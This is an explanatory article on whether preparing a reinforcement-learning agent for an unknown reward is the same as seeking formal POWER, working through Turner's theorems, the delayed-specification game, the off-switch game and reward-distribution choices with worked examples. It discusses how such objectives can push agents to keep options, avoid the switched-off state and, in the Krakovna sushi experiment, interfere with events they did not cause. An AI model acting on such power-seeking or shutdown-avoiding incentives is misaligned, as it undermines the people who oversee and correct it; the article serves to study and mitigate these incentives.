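# Does preparing an agent for any reward amount to seeking power?

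## Reward-free pretraining and power as average optimal value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score called reward. Usually a designer specifies the reward first and the agent then trains on it. In some newer methods, the agent trains in an environment before its task is chosen, and the designer supplies the reward afterwards, hoping the agent can then learn almost any task quickly.

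An agent prepared for any task seems much like a powerful agent, since we ordinarily call people powerful when they could carry out many different plans. Money and staying alive, for example, help people with very different plans. If preparing for an unknown reward were the same as gaining power, reward-free pretraining would push agents to collect options and avoid shutdown, whatever task they later received. We can work out fairly precisely whether the two are the same, because Alexander Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power mathematically. Turner and four co-authors later extended this work.

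### States, policies and discounting

The definition uses a standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this rule depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

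Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … in total. A reward two steps away is worth a quarter of the same reward now if γ = 0.5, and about 98% of it if γ = 0.99. Turner calls an agent with γ close to 1 farsighted.

A Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a discount factor. Turner calls this a rewardless MDP, and reward-free pretraining takes place in this setting.

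### Training before the reward arrives

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-free pretraining" to mean a stage in which the agent interacts with its environment before anyone specifies the reward. The agent may carry over to the later task stored data, a compact representation of the states, a learned model of how the environment responds, or a policy. With no reward to pursue, the agent needs a substitute, which we call a readiness objective.

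Many readiness objectives aim for coverage, which means visiting a wide range of states. Curiosity methods instead reward the agent for reaching states that its own model predicts badly, and skill-discovery methods have it learn a repertoire of behaviours with distinguishable outcomes. Pratticò and colleagues pursue coverage directly, looking for one fixed policy that spreads the agent's discounted time broadly over the states it can reach. In a finite environment where no two states count as similar, this means minimising the sum of d(s)², where d(s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s. The sum is smallest when the shares are equal, if the environment permits that. They focus on tasks that give no feedback until the agent stumbles on the goal, for which a policy that already visits many states is a good starting point.

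Zero-shot reinforcement learning is more ambitious. As *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, the agent learns about an environment without rewards and must then produce an optimal policy for any reward it is given, with no further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two methods that Touati and colleagues used in 2023, training on recorded transitions without rewards and on artificial tasks sampled from a prior distribution. In one method, each task is a list of weights, and a state's reward is the weighted sum of its learned features. When a real task arrives, the agent needs only a small number of states labeled with rewards to estimate the weights by linear regression, and it then runs the policy for those weights. The other method followed a similar protocol. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated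 movement tasks, it produced policies for unseen tasks that performed about 80% as well as leading methods trained to convergence on the task itself. Agents can therefore already be prepared in this way to a useful degree, at least in simulation.

### From optimal value to POWER

Under a given reward function, the value of a policy from a starting state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect. This equals the sum, over all states, of each state's reward multiplied by the agent's expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. The optimal value of the starting state, written V*(s), is the largest value that any policy achieves from it.

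The environment alone determines which lists are available, and the reward function determines only which of them is best. Some zero-shot methods rely on this separation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward-free class of these methods, in which the agent learns something like these lists for many policies without any reward. Once given a reward function, the agent chooses the policy with the highest total.

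Suppose the reward function is not known yet, only the distribution D from which it will be drawn. The average optimal value of a state s is the expectation of V*(s) over D. To compute it, one finds the best policy for each reward function separately, takes that policy's value under that reward function, and averages these values. Choosing the single policy with the best average score generally gives a lower number, because one policy then has to serve every reward function.

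POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from power in the everyday sense, is a normalized form of this average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the current state's reward, R(s), because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The remaining rewards, from the next step onwards, have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This total is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction divides by this total, which turns a sum that would diverge into an average reward per future step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then so does POWER.

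In the 2019 version, every state's reward comes from the same distribution, so POWER ranks states in the same order as average optimal value. If the distribution favours some states, subtracting each state's own reward can change the ranking, since a state may have a high average optimal value merely because its own reward tends to be high.

### Where the definition comes from

Turner came to study power through a more practical problem, the side effects of badly specified goals. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, he had proposed a method called attainable utility preservation, in which an agent pursues its goal but is penalized for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner calls this ability "attainable utility". It is how well the agent could do at a given goal from its current state, which in an MDP is the optimal value. In one of their test environments,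 the agent can shove a box irreversibly into a corner on its way to the target, or take a slightly longer path around it. Shoving the box changes how well the agent could do at other goals, so the penalty favours the longer path without the agent needing any instructions about boxes.

The other goals in those experiments were randomly generated reward functions. It is not obvious why protecting an agent's ability to do random things should protect its ability to do what its designers really wanted. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had no formal answer when he wrote the first paper, and wrote the paper on power to find one. The 2019 version covers deterministic environments. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), written with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli, allows random transitions and a much wider class of reward distributions.

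Turner takes the idea of power as "the ability to accomplish goals in general" from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues. His companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, connects it with what Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* calls the dispositional view, which treats power as a capacity to bring about outcomes. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the essay, saying that he still considered its narrow technical claims correct but now thought it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. That is a serious reservation about using the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave, but it doesn't affect the definition of power, which is what a comparison with readiness objectives needs.

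### A small environment

An agent can move from its start state to A, B or C. If it moves to A, it is switched off and stays there permanently. From B it must move to one of two permanent end states, and from C to one of three. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

An agent in A has no choices left, so its future reward per step is a single draw. An agent in B that knows its reward function goes to the better of two end states and stays there, and an agent in C goes to the best of three. POWER is therefore the expected maximum of one, two or three draws. The chance that n independent draws all fall below x is xⁿ, so the chance that the largest exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected maximum, n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for A, 2/3 for B and 3/4 for C.

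The formula gives the same answer. With γ = 0.9 the figures are:

| State | Permanent states on offer | Average optimal value | After subtracting the current reward | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 2/3 |
| C | 3 | 7.25 | 6.75 | 3/4 |

With γ = 0.99, the average optimal values rise to 50, 66.5 and 74.75, while the last column does not change. Each further end state adds less to that column than the one before. The second adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and a fourth would add 1/20.

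An action is power-seeking, in Turner's sense, when it leads to states of higher expected POWER than some alternative does. Stepping to B is therefore power-seeking relative to A, but not relative to C. The start state has more POWER than any of the three, close to 6/7 for a very farsighted agent, because the agent can still reach all six permanent states (A and the five end states). Even stepping to C lowers the agent's POWER, since it rules out some of those states.

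The discount factor had no effect on the three values because the agent chooses at once in both B and C. It matters when the timing differs. Turner compares a state that offers two end states immediately with one that offers three after a wait of one step. The first has POWER 2/3. The second has POWER (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is larger only when γ exceeds 2/3, so an impatient agent has more POWER in the first state even though it offers fewer options.

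High POWER also differs from being optimal under most reward functions, although the two often go together. A very farsighted agent that already knows its reward function in the start state heads for the best of the six permanent states, which lies beyond C for half of all reward functions, lies beyond B for a third, and is A itself for a sixth. Here the action that leads to the most POWER is also the one most often optimal, and the theorems of the 2021 paper give conditions under which this pattern holds more widely. But Turner constructs an environment in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

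### What a comparison has to fix

The values 2/3 and 3/4 assume that the agent learns its reward function while it can still choose. If it learned the reward only after entering an end state, having three end states to choose from at C would not help it, and it would average 1/2 there, as in A. Judging a readiness objective therefore requires specifying the revelation time, the step at which the agent is told its reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies a two-player game with this structure, in which a human communicates the objective to an AI system only later. The system does best by maximizing its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible.

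The values also depend on the distribution. If D always gave A, the switched-off state, a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, A would have POWER 1, and B and C would have none. A claim that a training method maximizes POWER is therefore incomplete unless it specifies D, and the method's developers may not know which distribution the agent will eventually face. Touati and colleagues had to choose a prior over tasks before they could train, and later users may not draw their tasks from it.

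Training may teach an agent the way from C to each of its three end states, which lets it attain the average optimal value that C allows. Training may also move the agent from B's side of the environment to C's, if a path exists, which raises the average optimal value available to it. Only the move increases POWER, since the definition already assumes the best policy for every reward. Whether training can change the agent's position matters under the coverage objective. In the small environment, a very farsighted agent that spreads its time as evenly as possible ends up in each of the six permanent states equally often, so it enters A in one run out of six. This does the agent no harm if every run begins again from the start state, but if there is only one run, the agent has a one-in-six chance of being switched off before its task arrives.

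## Deciding when the agent learns its reward

In the small environment, C offered the agent more than A only because the agent learned its reward function before choosing an end state. To see how much this timing matters, we can start with an agent that never learns its reward function.

### An agent that never learns its reward

Suppose the agent knows only the distribution D. The true reward function still determines its return, but the agent sees no rewards as it acts, so it can't work out which function it has. The best it can do is optimize the mean reward R̄, which gives each state its average reward over D.

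Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove this as a step in their work on agents that infer a person's goals from the person's behaviour. A policy's expected return averages over two kinds of chance, the reward function and the path the agent takes. The policy cannot respond to a reward function it does not know, so each path is equally likely whichever reward function D produces. As long as returns are bounded, we may therefore average over the reward functions first, which turns every R(s) into R̄(s). If V(s, π, R) is the value of following policy π from state s under reward function R, then

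E[V(s, π, R)] = V(s, π, R̄)

and the policy that maximizes one side also maximizes the other.

In the small environment, every state has a mean reward of 1/2, so an agent that never learns its reward function averages 1/2 per step whatever it does. For that agent, the switched-off state A is as good as C. If one end state had a mean reward of 0.6, the agent should go there and stay, however many other end states it could reach.

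The result concerns average return, which designers do not always want to maximize. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) gives robotics, finance and healthcare as fields where a policy should perform acceptably even if the true reward function is unfavourable. Suppose one end state always gives a reward of 0.4, while another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second has the higher mean, but an agent guarding against the worst case would choose the first. POWER is an average, so comparing a readiness objective with it requires using expected return.

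### The value of being told

Now suppose the agent learns its reward function when it is in state s, before it makes any further choice. It can then pick the best policy for that function, so its expected return is the average optimal value of s.

This can never be worse than remaining ignorant. For any reward function R and any policy π, the optimal value V*(s) is by definition at least V(s, π, R). Averaging both sides over D preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side becomes V(s, π, R̄). Since this holds for every policy, it holds for the one that is best under the mean reward:

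E[max over π of V(s, π, R)] ≥ max over π of E[V(s, π, R)]

The best average value an agent can achieve over D is at least as high when it can choose a different policy for each reward function as when it must use one policy for all of them. The two values are equal only if a single policy is optimal for every reward function that D produces, apart from a set with probability zero.

The gap between the two sides is the value of being told the reward. Decision theorists call this kind of quantity the expected value of perfect information. It cannot be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. With γ = 0.9, the average optimal values of A, B and C were 5, 6.5 and 7.25, and an agent that never learns its reward gets 5 in all three. Being told the reward is worth nothing in A, 1.5 in B and 2.25 in C, so it is worth more where the agent has more left to decide.

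The two sides are easy to confuse when described in words. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of the power-seeking theorems, describes a first version of power as "the expected value of the optimal policy given uncertainty about rewards". A reader could take this to mean one policy chosen by an agent that remains uncertain, but the accompanying formula gives the larger quantity.

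An agent may also have some evidence about its reward function without knowing the function itself. It should then optimize the mean reward given that evidence, as Schwarzer and colleagues' result implies. Suppose an agent in C learns only which of two particular end states is better. It should go to the better of the two, which has a mean reward of 2/3, rather than to the third, which still has a mean of 1/2. Its reward then averages 2/3 per future step, compared with 1/2 with no information and 3/4 with complete information, which POWER assumes.

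*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) relies on the same inequality. A robot is unsure whether an action would be good for a human, and it can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Acting is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the human knows the value and allows the action only when it is good, waiting is worth 1/2 on average. A robot that already knew the value would gain nothing by waiting.

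### The delayed-specification game

So far, the agent has learned its reward either immediately or never. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies what an agent should do when it expects to learn its reward later. The paper models this as a two-player game between a human who knows the reward function and an assistant who knows only the distribution D. The same game appears in Turner's dissertation.

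The game assumes that both players always see the current state, so the assistant is uncertain only about the reward. At some random step t, the human announces the complete reward function, which assigns one number to every state. The announcement is always true, and the assistant gets no hints before then. The announcement does not change the environment, and its timing does not depend on the assistant's actions. The assistant therefore cannot hasten, delay or prevent the announcement, which is a strong assumption for an agent that shares an environment with the people who instruct it.

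Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does not yet know the destination but can prepare by moving close to many likely pickups. The game also counts rewards collected during the wait. For the driver, that would mean counting the cost of fuel and any parking charges before a passenger calls.

Once the assistant hears the reward function, it should follow an optimal policy for that function. The only remaining choice is the waiting policy, which governs its behaviour before the announcement. If the announcement comes at step 0, the assistant never uses its waiting policy, so every waiting policy is equally good. This is the case for a zero-shot agent that starts each task afresh, already knowing the reward. As the expected time until the announcement grows without limit, the assistant can do no better than maximize the mean reward.

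### Splitting the return at the revelation time

The central result, Theorem 2.7 in the paper, divides the assistant's expected return into mean reward and POWER. Its proof takes four steps.

Start with a fixed revelation time t and one reward function R. The assistant visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ puts it on a per-step scale. Up to step t − 1 the assistant follows its waiting policy, and from step t it follows the best policy for R, so the normalized return is the expected value of

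(1 − γ) · [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*(sₜ)]

Next, we average over D. Neither the waiting policy nor the revelation time can depend on R, so each path up to sₜ has the same probability under every reward function. Averaging therefore replaces each R(sᵢ) with R̄(sᵢ), as it did for the agent that never learns its reward. It also replaces V*(sₜ) with the average optimal value of sₜ, because from that step on the assistant has a separate policy for each reward function.

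The third step rearranges the definition of POWER:

average optimal value of s = R̄(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(s)

Finally, substitute this for the average optimal value of sₜ. Multiplied by (1 − γ)γᵗ, it becomes (1 − γ)γᵗR̄(sₜ) + γᵗ⁺¹POWER(sₜ). The first part joins the other mean rewards, which now run up to and including step t. Averaging over the possible paths and revelation times gives the theorem:

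normalized return = E[(1 − γ) · (R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ))] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)]

The first term is the mean reward that the assistant collects while waiting, up to and including step t, when it learns its reward. The second term is its discounted POWER at step t. A good waiting policy trades off the two terms. POWER excludes the current state's reward, so the first term includes the mean reward at step t.

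### When the best waiting policy maximizes POWER

The first term does not affect the choice if the mean reward is the same number c in every state, as happens when every state draws its reward from the same distribution. The term then equals c times the average of 1 − γᵗ⁺¹, which depends on the revelation time but not on where the assistant goes. The assistant cannot influence the revelation time, so it can improve only the second term.

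The first term also drops out in the limit as γ approaches 1, because its discount weights add up to 1 − γᵗ⁺¹, which approaches zero for any finite t. A finite wait has no effect on the average over an unlimited future. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* establishes that POWER converges in this limit, so the second term remains meaningful.

By Proposition 2.8, if the mean reward is equal in all states, or if γ = 1, a waiting policy is optimal if and only if it maximizes E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)], the expected discounted POWER when the agent learns its reward. Under either condition, preparing for the unknown reward is the same optimization problem as seeking POWER.

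Only POWER at the time of the announcement matters, so the assistant need not move to a higher-POWER state at every step. It can pass through a state with few options on its way to one with many, if the announcement is unlikely to come before it gets there. A state with many options is worth little if the assistant must use them up before it learns its reward.

The opposite case is possible too. If POWER is equal in all states, the second term is the same for every waiting policy, and the assistant should simply maximize the mean reward it collects. (The statement of the proposition ends the sum of mean rewards at step t − 1, but the proof correctly carries it to step t.)

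### Two ways for readiness and POWER to part

In the small environment, suppose γ = 0.9 and the assistant learns its reward after one step, when it has entered A, B or C but not yet left. All states have mean reward 1/2. The first term is then 0.1 · (0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.095 for all three choices, and the second is 0.81 times POWER.

| State entered | Mean reward while waiting | Discounted POWER | Normalized return |
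|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.095 | 0.4050 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.095 | 0.5400 | 0.635 |
| C | 0.095 | 0.6075 | 0.7025 |

The assistant should enter C, the state with the most POWER. If the announcement came one step later, when the assistant was already in an end state, all three routes would return 0.5.

If every possible reward in B rises by the same amount m and the other states' rewards stay the same, the POWER of B is still 2/3, because POWER leaves out the current state's reward. But an assistant that enters B collects an extra 0.1 · 0.9 · m = 0.09m. Once m is greater than 0.75, B's return of 0.635 + 0.09m exceeds C's 0.7025, so the best-prepared assistant now enters B, the state with less POWER. With m = 1, for example, B returns 0.725.

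For a discount factor γ, B is the better choice when m exceeds γ/(12(1 − γ)), a threshold that rises from about 0.083 at γ = 0.5 to 8.25 at γ = 0.99. A farsighted agent needs a large reward along the way to justify giving up an end state, and no fixed reward is enough as γ approaches 1. This agrees with the proposition, under which POWER determines the choice at γ = 1 even if mean rewards differ.

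In this example, average optimal value still gives the right choice. B's average optimal value is 6.5 + m, which exceeds C's 7.25 when m is above 0.75, the same threshold as before. Only one step of the wait involves a choice, so the assistant's return is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the average optimal value of the state it enters. If rewards during the wait differ between routes, average optimal value can also give the wrong choice, as happens when the revelation time is uncertain.

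Reward-free pretraining may also count fewer rewards than the game does. If nobody scores what the agent does before its task arrives, the mean rewards up to step t − 1 drop out. For any D, the readiness objective is then to maximize the expected value of γᵗ times the average optimal value of sₜ, the state at revelation. This coincides with maximizing POWER only if the mean reward of sₜ does not affect the choice.

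### A constant chance of learning the reward

The designer may not know when the announcement will come. Turner and colleagues give special attention to the case in which, at each step from the first onwards, the announcement comes with the same probability p if it has not already come. The average wait is then 1/p steps. If the designer knows only this average, the distribution adds the least further information about the timing. The expected remaining wait also stays the same however long the assistant has waited, so the assistant can use one fixed rule for choosing an action in each state.

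The best waiting policy in this case is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with the reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · (average optimal value of s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. This is Theorem 2.9. To see where the formula comes from, consider what the assistant gains from being in state sᵢ at some step i ≥ 1. With probability (1 − p)ⁱ it is still waiting after that step, and it collects the mean reward of sᵢ. With probability (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹p the announcement comes at exactly that step, and the assistant collects the average optimal value instead. Both amounts carry the usual discount γⁱ. Taking out the common factor (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹γⁱ leaves R′(sᵢ), and each further step multiplies that factor by (1 − p)γ. The start state contributes the same amount under every policy.

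The theorem makes the problem much easier to solve. Planning under this sort of hidden information is very hard in general (PSPACE-hard), but ordinary MDPs can be solved efficiently. With the theorem, the designer can compute the average optimal value of each state, add the mean reward in the right proportion and apply a standard MDP algorithm.

Whether readiness follows POWER depends heavily on the weight p. In the small environment, with γ = 0.9 and the extra reward m in B, the assistant must move on after one step, and all end states are equally good for an assistant that is still waiting. Its choice therefore depends only on the difference between R′(B) and R′(C), which is m − 0.75p, so it prefers B when m is above 0.75p. If the announcement is certain to come after one step, p = 1 and this threshold is 0.75, as before. The threshold falls to 0.375 if p = 0.5 and to 0.075 if p = 0.1.

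Suppose that p = 0.5 and m = 0.5. C has more POWER than B and a higher average optimal value, 7.25 against 7. But B is the better choice, because half the time the announcement comes too late for the assistant to use C's extra end state, while the extra reward in B is certain. An assistant preparing as well as possible for its unknown reward would therefore maximize neither POWER nor average optimal value here.

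The same theorem helps distinguish the game from attainable utility preservation, the method that first led Turner to study power. Turner and colleagues rewrite R′ using a comparison policy, such as doing nothing. The assistant then receives the mean reward of its state, minus p/(1 − p) times any shortfall in average optimal value relative to the state it would have reached under the comparison policy. The comparison does not change which policy is best, because the assistant cannot affect where the comparison policy would have led.

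This looks much like the penalty in attainable utility preservation, but that penalty uses the absolute size of the change, so the agent is penalised as much for gaining the ability to achieve other goals as for losing it. In the delayed-specification game, a gain counts in the agent's favour. The two objectives therefore treat power-seeking differently, and Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method for avoiding side effects as a solution to the game.

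### Future tasks and the incentive to interfere

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had already proposed an objective close to this one. They wanted an agent to finish its current task without needless damage, so they rewarded it for remaining able to do an unknown second task. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room, for example, can no longer put flowers in it. The environment does not reset between the two tasks, so the effects of the first carry over to the second.

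In their method, every state is equally likely to be the goal of the future task. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and other states earn nothing. If the shortest route to a goal takes N steps, the optimal value is γᴺ, or 0.729 for a goal three steps away when γ = 0.9. A goal out of reach has value 0. The agent's extra reward in each state is the average of these values over all goals, multiplied by 1 − γ and by a factor β that sets the importance of future tasks. The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at that step and a new one begins. In a state where the current task has definitely ended, the agent receives the average multiplied by β alone. *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses the case γ = 1, in which the extra reward is zero except in these final states.

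Turner and colleagues regard this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, with goal rewards and p = 1 − γ. The match is only approximate because the agent already knows the reward for its current task, which takes the place of the mean reward. The designer can also choose β freely, and normally picks the largest value that still lets the agent complete the current task, whereas in the theorem p fixes the balance.

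Krakovna and colleagues found that preparing for future tasks in this way gives the agent a reason to interfere with events it did not cause. In their simplest example, the agent moves by default from one state to a second and cannot return, but it can choose to stay in the first. If each state is equally likely to be the goal and γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 0.95 in the first state, from which the agent can reach either goal, and 0.5 in the second. An agent with no current task therefore prefers to stay in the first state. It would accept the default only if the second state were at least ten times as likely as the first to be the goal.

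To remove this incentive, they compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy for the same number of steps. The agent gets credit for a future goal only once both have reached it. In a deterministic environment, this caps the value of each goal at what the reference agent could achieve. If the agent stays in the first state of the example while the reference agent moves to the second, the first goal is now worth 0 and the second 0.9, for an average of 0.45. Moving with the reference agent gives 0.5, so the agent no longer has a reason to stay.

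They tested both versions in small grid environments. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it, and the agent has an unrelated goal to reach. An agent that learned exact values for future tasks took the sushi off the belt in every episode when it had no reference agent to compare itself with, and never did so when it had one. When a neural network estimated the values, adding the reference agent reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The comparison did not make the agent more careless in a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way. Both exact versions of the future-task agent went around the boxes, while an agent without any extra reward pushed them into positions from which it could not recover them.

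The sushi result is direct but very small-scale evidence that an objective meant to keep an agent ready for later tasks can lead it to take control of things it would otherwise have left alone. The capped version still prepares the agent for later tasks but doesn't reward it for having more options than it would have under the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the cap removes the incentive to interfere, but their proof covers only deterministic environments. The designer must also choose the default policy, which may be difficult where "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning.

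## Choosing the reward distribution

Preparing for an unknown reward amounts to maximizing POWER when every state has the same mean reward, or when γ = 1. The designer has to choose D, which determines whether every state has the same mean reward. But equal mean rewards do not guarantee that POWER measures how many options an agent has. If C's three end states always had the same reward as one another, an agent in C would gain nothing from having three of them, even if every state had a mean reward of 1/2.

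We therefore need to run two tests on D. D passes the mean-reward test if R̄(s) is the same in every state, and the options test if swapping the rewards of any two states leaves the distribution unchanged. If D passes the options test, a state that offers everything another state offers, and more, never has less POWER. Any D that passes the options test also passes the mean-reward test, since interchangeable states must have the same mean, but the reverse is not true. Setting γ = 1 makes the mean-reward test unnecessary, but we still need the options test.

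### Mean reward under common distributions

The simplest D draws each state's reward independently from one distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Every state then has the same mean reward, here 1/2, and swapping states leaves D unchanged, so D passes both tests. Turner and colleagues evaluated agents on 1,000 reward functions sampled this way. A finite sample passes the tests only approximately. With 1,000 reward functions, a state's average reward typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.01, which slightly favours some states over others.

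*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) generates training environments from a more elaborate distribution, with a reward for each state-action pair. Most of these rewards are zero, because each pair keeps its reward with a probability that averages 1/3. The nonzero rewards have an average size of 2/7. On average, half are positive and half are negative, so the mean reward is 0 for every pair. All pairs in an environment share the same probability of keeping a reward, so their rewards are not independent. Swapping two pairs still leaves the distribution unchanged, which is all the options test requires.

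Goal rewards can also pass both tests. If D assigns a reward of 1 to one of n states, each equally likely, every state has a mean reward of 1/n. Krakovna and colleagues used this distribution for their future tasks.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows how to train zero-shot methods for average performance under several reward distributions that assume little about the later tasks. These distributions depend on ρ(s), the share of states in the training data that are s.

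Under the white-noise prior, the probability density of a reward function r is proportional to

exp(−½ · Σ ρ(s) r(s)²)

with the sum running over all states. Each reward is then an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s). D passes the mean-reward test, but it passes the options test only if all states are equally common in the data, because rare states have more variable rewards.

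Successor features, the older zero-shot method, also relies on an unstated assumption that rewards are white noise. It approximates each reward function as a weighted sum of learned features, then follows the best policy for that approximation. Ollivier proves that, for given features, this approach does best on average if the rewards are white noise. A training method can therefore depend on a particular D even if its developers never specified one.

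The Dirichlet prior makes rewards smoother. It replaces the sum in the white-noise formula with

average of (r(s) − r(s′))² over recorded transitions from s to s′, plus α · Σ ρ(s) r(s)²

Reward functions that change sharply from one state to the next are therefore unlikely, so neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. The first term does not change when every reward rises by the same amount, so the second term, with α > 0, is needed to constrain the overall level of reward. Replacing r with −r leaves the density unchanged, so each state again has mean reward 0. The options test generally fails because swapping a neighbouring state with a distant one changes which rewards tend to be similar.

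Drawing goals from a dataset can give states different mean rewards. If D picks a goal at random from the recorded states and gives it a reward of 1, state s is the goal with probability ρ(s). Its mean reward is therefore ρ(s), which is the same for every state only if all states are equally common in the data. If some are more common, an agent that earns rewards while it waits has a reason to stay in them, whatever options are available there.

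Ollivier's version gives the chosen goal a reward of 1/ρ(s) instead. The mean reward is then ρ(s) · 1/ρ(s) = 1 in every state that occurs in the data. Ollivier introduces the factor because the chance of hitting one exact state in a continuous space is usually zero, so a reward of 1 there would give every policy a value of zero. Dividing by ρ prevents this and, as a side effect, makes D pass the mean-reward test.

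| Distribution | Mean reward of state s | Passes the mean-reward test | Passes the options test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, identically distributed | The common mean | Yes | Yes |
| Goal chosen uniformly from n states | 1/n | Yes | Yes |
| White noise | 0 | Yes | Only if ρ is uniform |
| Dirichlet | 0 | Yes | Not in general |
| Goal from data, reward 1 | ρ(s) | Only if ρ is uniform | Only if ρ is uniform |
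| Goal from data, reward 1/ρ(s) | 1 | Yes | Only if ρ is uniform |

Ollivier also combines several such goals in one reward function, with random weights that may be negative. These "scattered" rewards still have a constant mean, because each goal contributes the same amount to every state on average. Any mixture of distributions that pass the mean-reward test also passes it, because the mixture's mean reward is the weighted average of the separate means.

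### Rewards without a bound

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* assumes bounded rewards, which ensures that the average optimal value exists. Normal rewards are unbounded, so the theorems as stated do not cover the white-noise and Dirichlet priors. In a finite environment, however, POWER is well defined if the largest absolute reward over all states has a finite average. POWER averages future rewards with weights that add up to 1, so its absolute value cannot exceed that average. Normal rewards satisfy this weaker condition, and the proof that a constant mean reward makes readiness equal POWER still works.

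POWER under white noise depends on the number of states, though. The paper proves that POWER is at most the expected largest reward, and equals it if the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. Suppose such an environment has n states, all equally common in the data. White noise gives each reward a variance of n, so POWER is about 25 when n = 100 and about 385 when n = 10,000. It grows without limit as the states become finer, so it has no direct meaning in a continuous space unless the designer rescales the rewards.

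### Three changes to the small environment

With independent uniform rewards, A, B and C have POWER 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Changing only the reward distribution D can alter both these values and their order.

Suppose D gives a reward of 1 to a single goal state, chosen uniformly from the nine. An agent in A earns future reward only if A is the goal, an agent in B only if the goal is one of its two end states, and an agent in C only if it is one of its three. POWER is therefore 1/9 in A, 2/9 in B and 3/9 in C. The order is the same as before, but each extra end state now adds the same amount. Under independent uniform rewards, the third end state added only half as much as the second, because the agent often already had a good one.

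Sparse independent rewards behave much like goals. If each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, POWER is 0.0100 in A, 0.0199 in B and 0.0297 in C, nearly proportional to the number of end states.

Distributions that pass the options test can still rank two states differently by POWER if neither state offers everything the other does. Turner compares two end states available at once with three available after a one-step wait. Under independent uniform rewards, the three have more POWER when γ is above 2/3. Under uniform goals, POWER is 2/n for the two immediate end states and (1 + 2γ)/n for the three delayed ones, so the threshold is 1/2. At γ = 0.6, the two distributions therefore rank the states in opposite orders.

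If rewards are again independent and uniform, but every reward function adds a bonus b to the reward of A, the POWER of A becomes 1/2 + b. This exceeds C's 3/4 once b is greater than 1/4, so A, the switched-off state, then has the most POWER of the three states. The agent has no more control there than before, but its only possible outcome is now better on average than the best of C's three outcomes.

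The mean-reward test also fails with the bonus, so readiness and POWER can rank the options differently. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent learns its reward after one step. Entering A has a normalized return of 0.5 + 0.9b, compared with 0.7025 for C, so the best-prepared agent enters A when b is above 0.225. With b = 0.24, the agent should enter A even though C has slightly more POWER (0.75 against 0.74).

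The third change removes the bonus and gives C's three end states one shared draw. They might be three rooms that differ only in wall colour, when no task depends on colour. An agent in C now gains nothing by choosing between them, so C's POWER falls to 1/2, below B's 2/3. Every state still has a mean reward of 1/2, so a well-prepared agent maximizes POWER, which means entering B.

| Distribution | POWER of A | POWER of B | POWER of C | Constant mean reward |
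|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Uniform goals over nine states | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | Yes |
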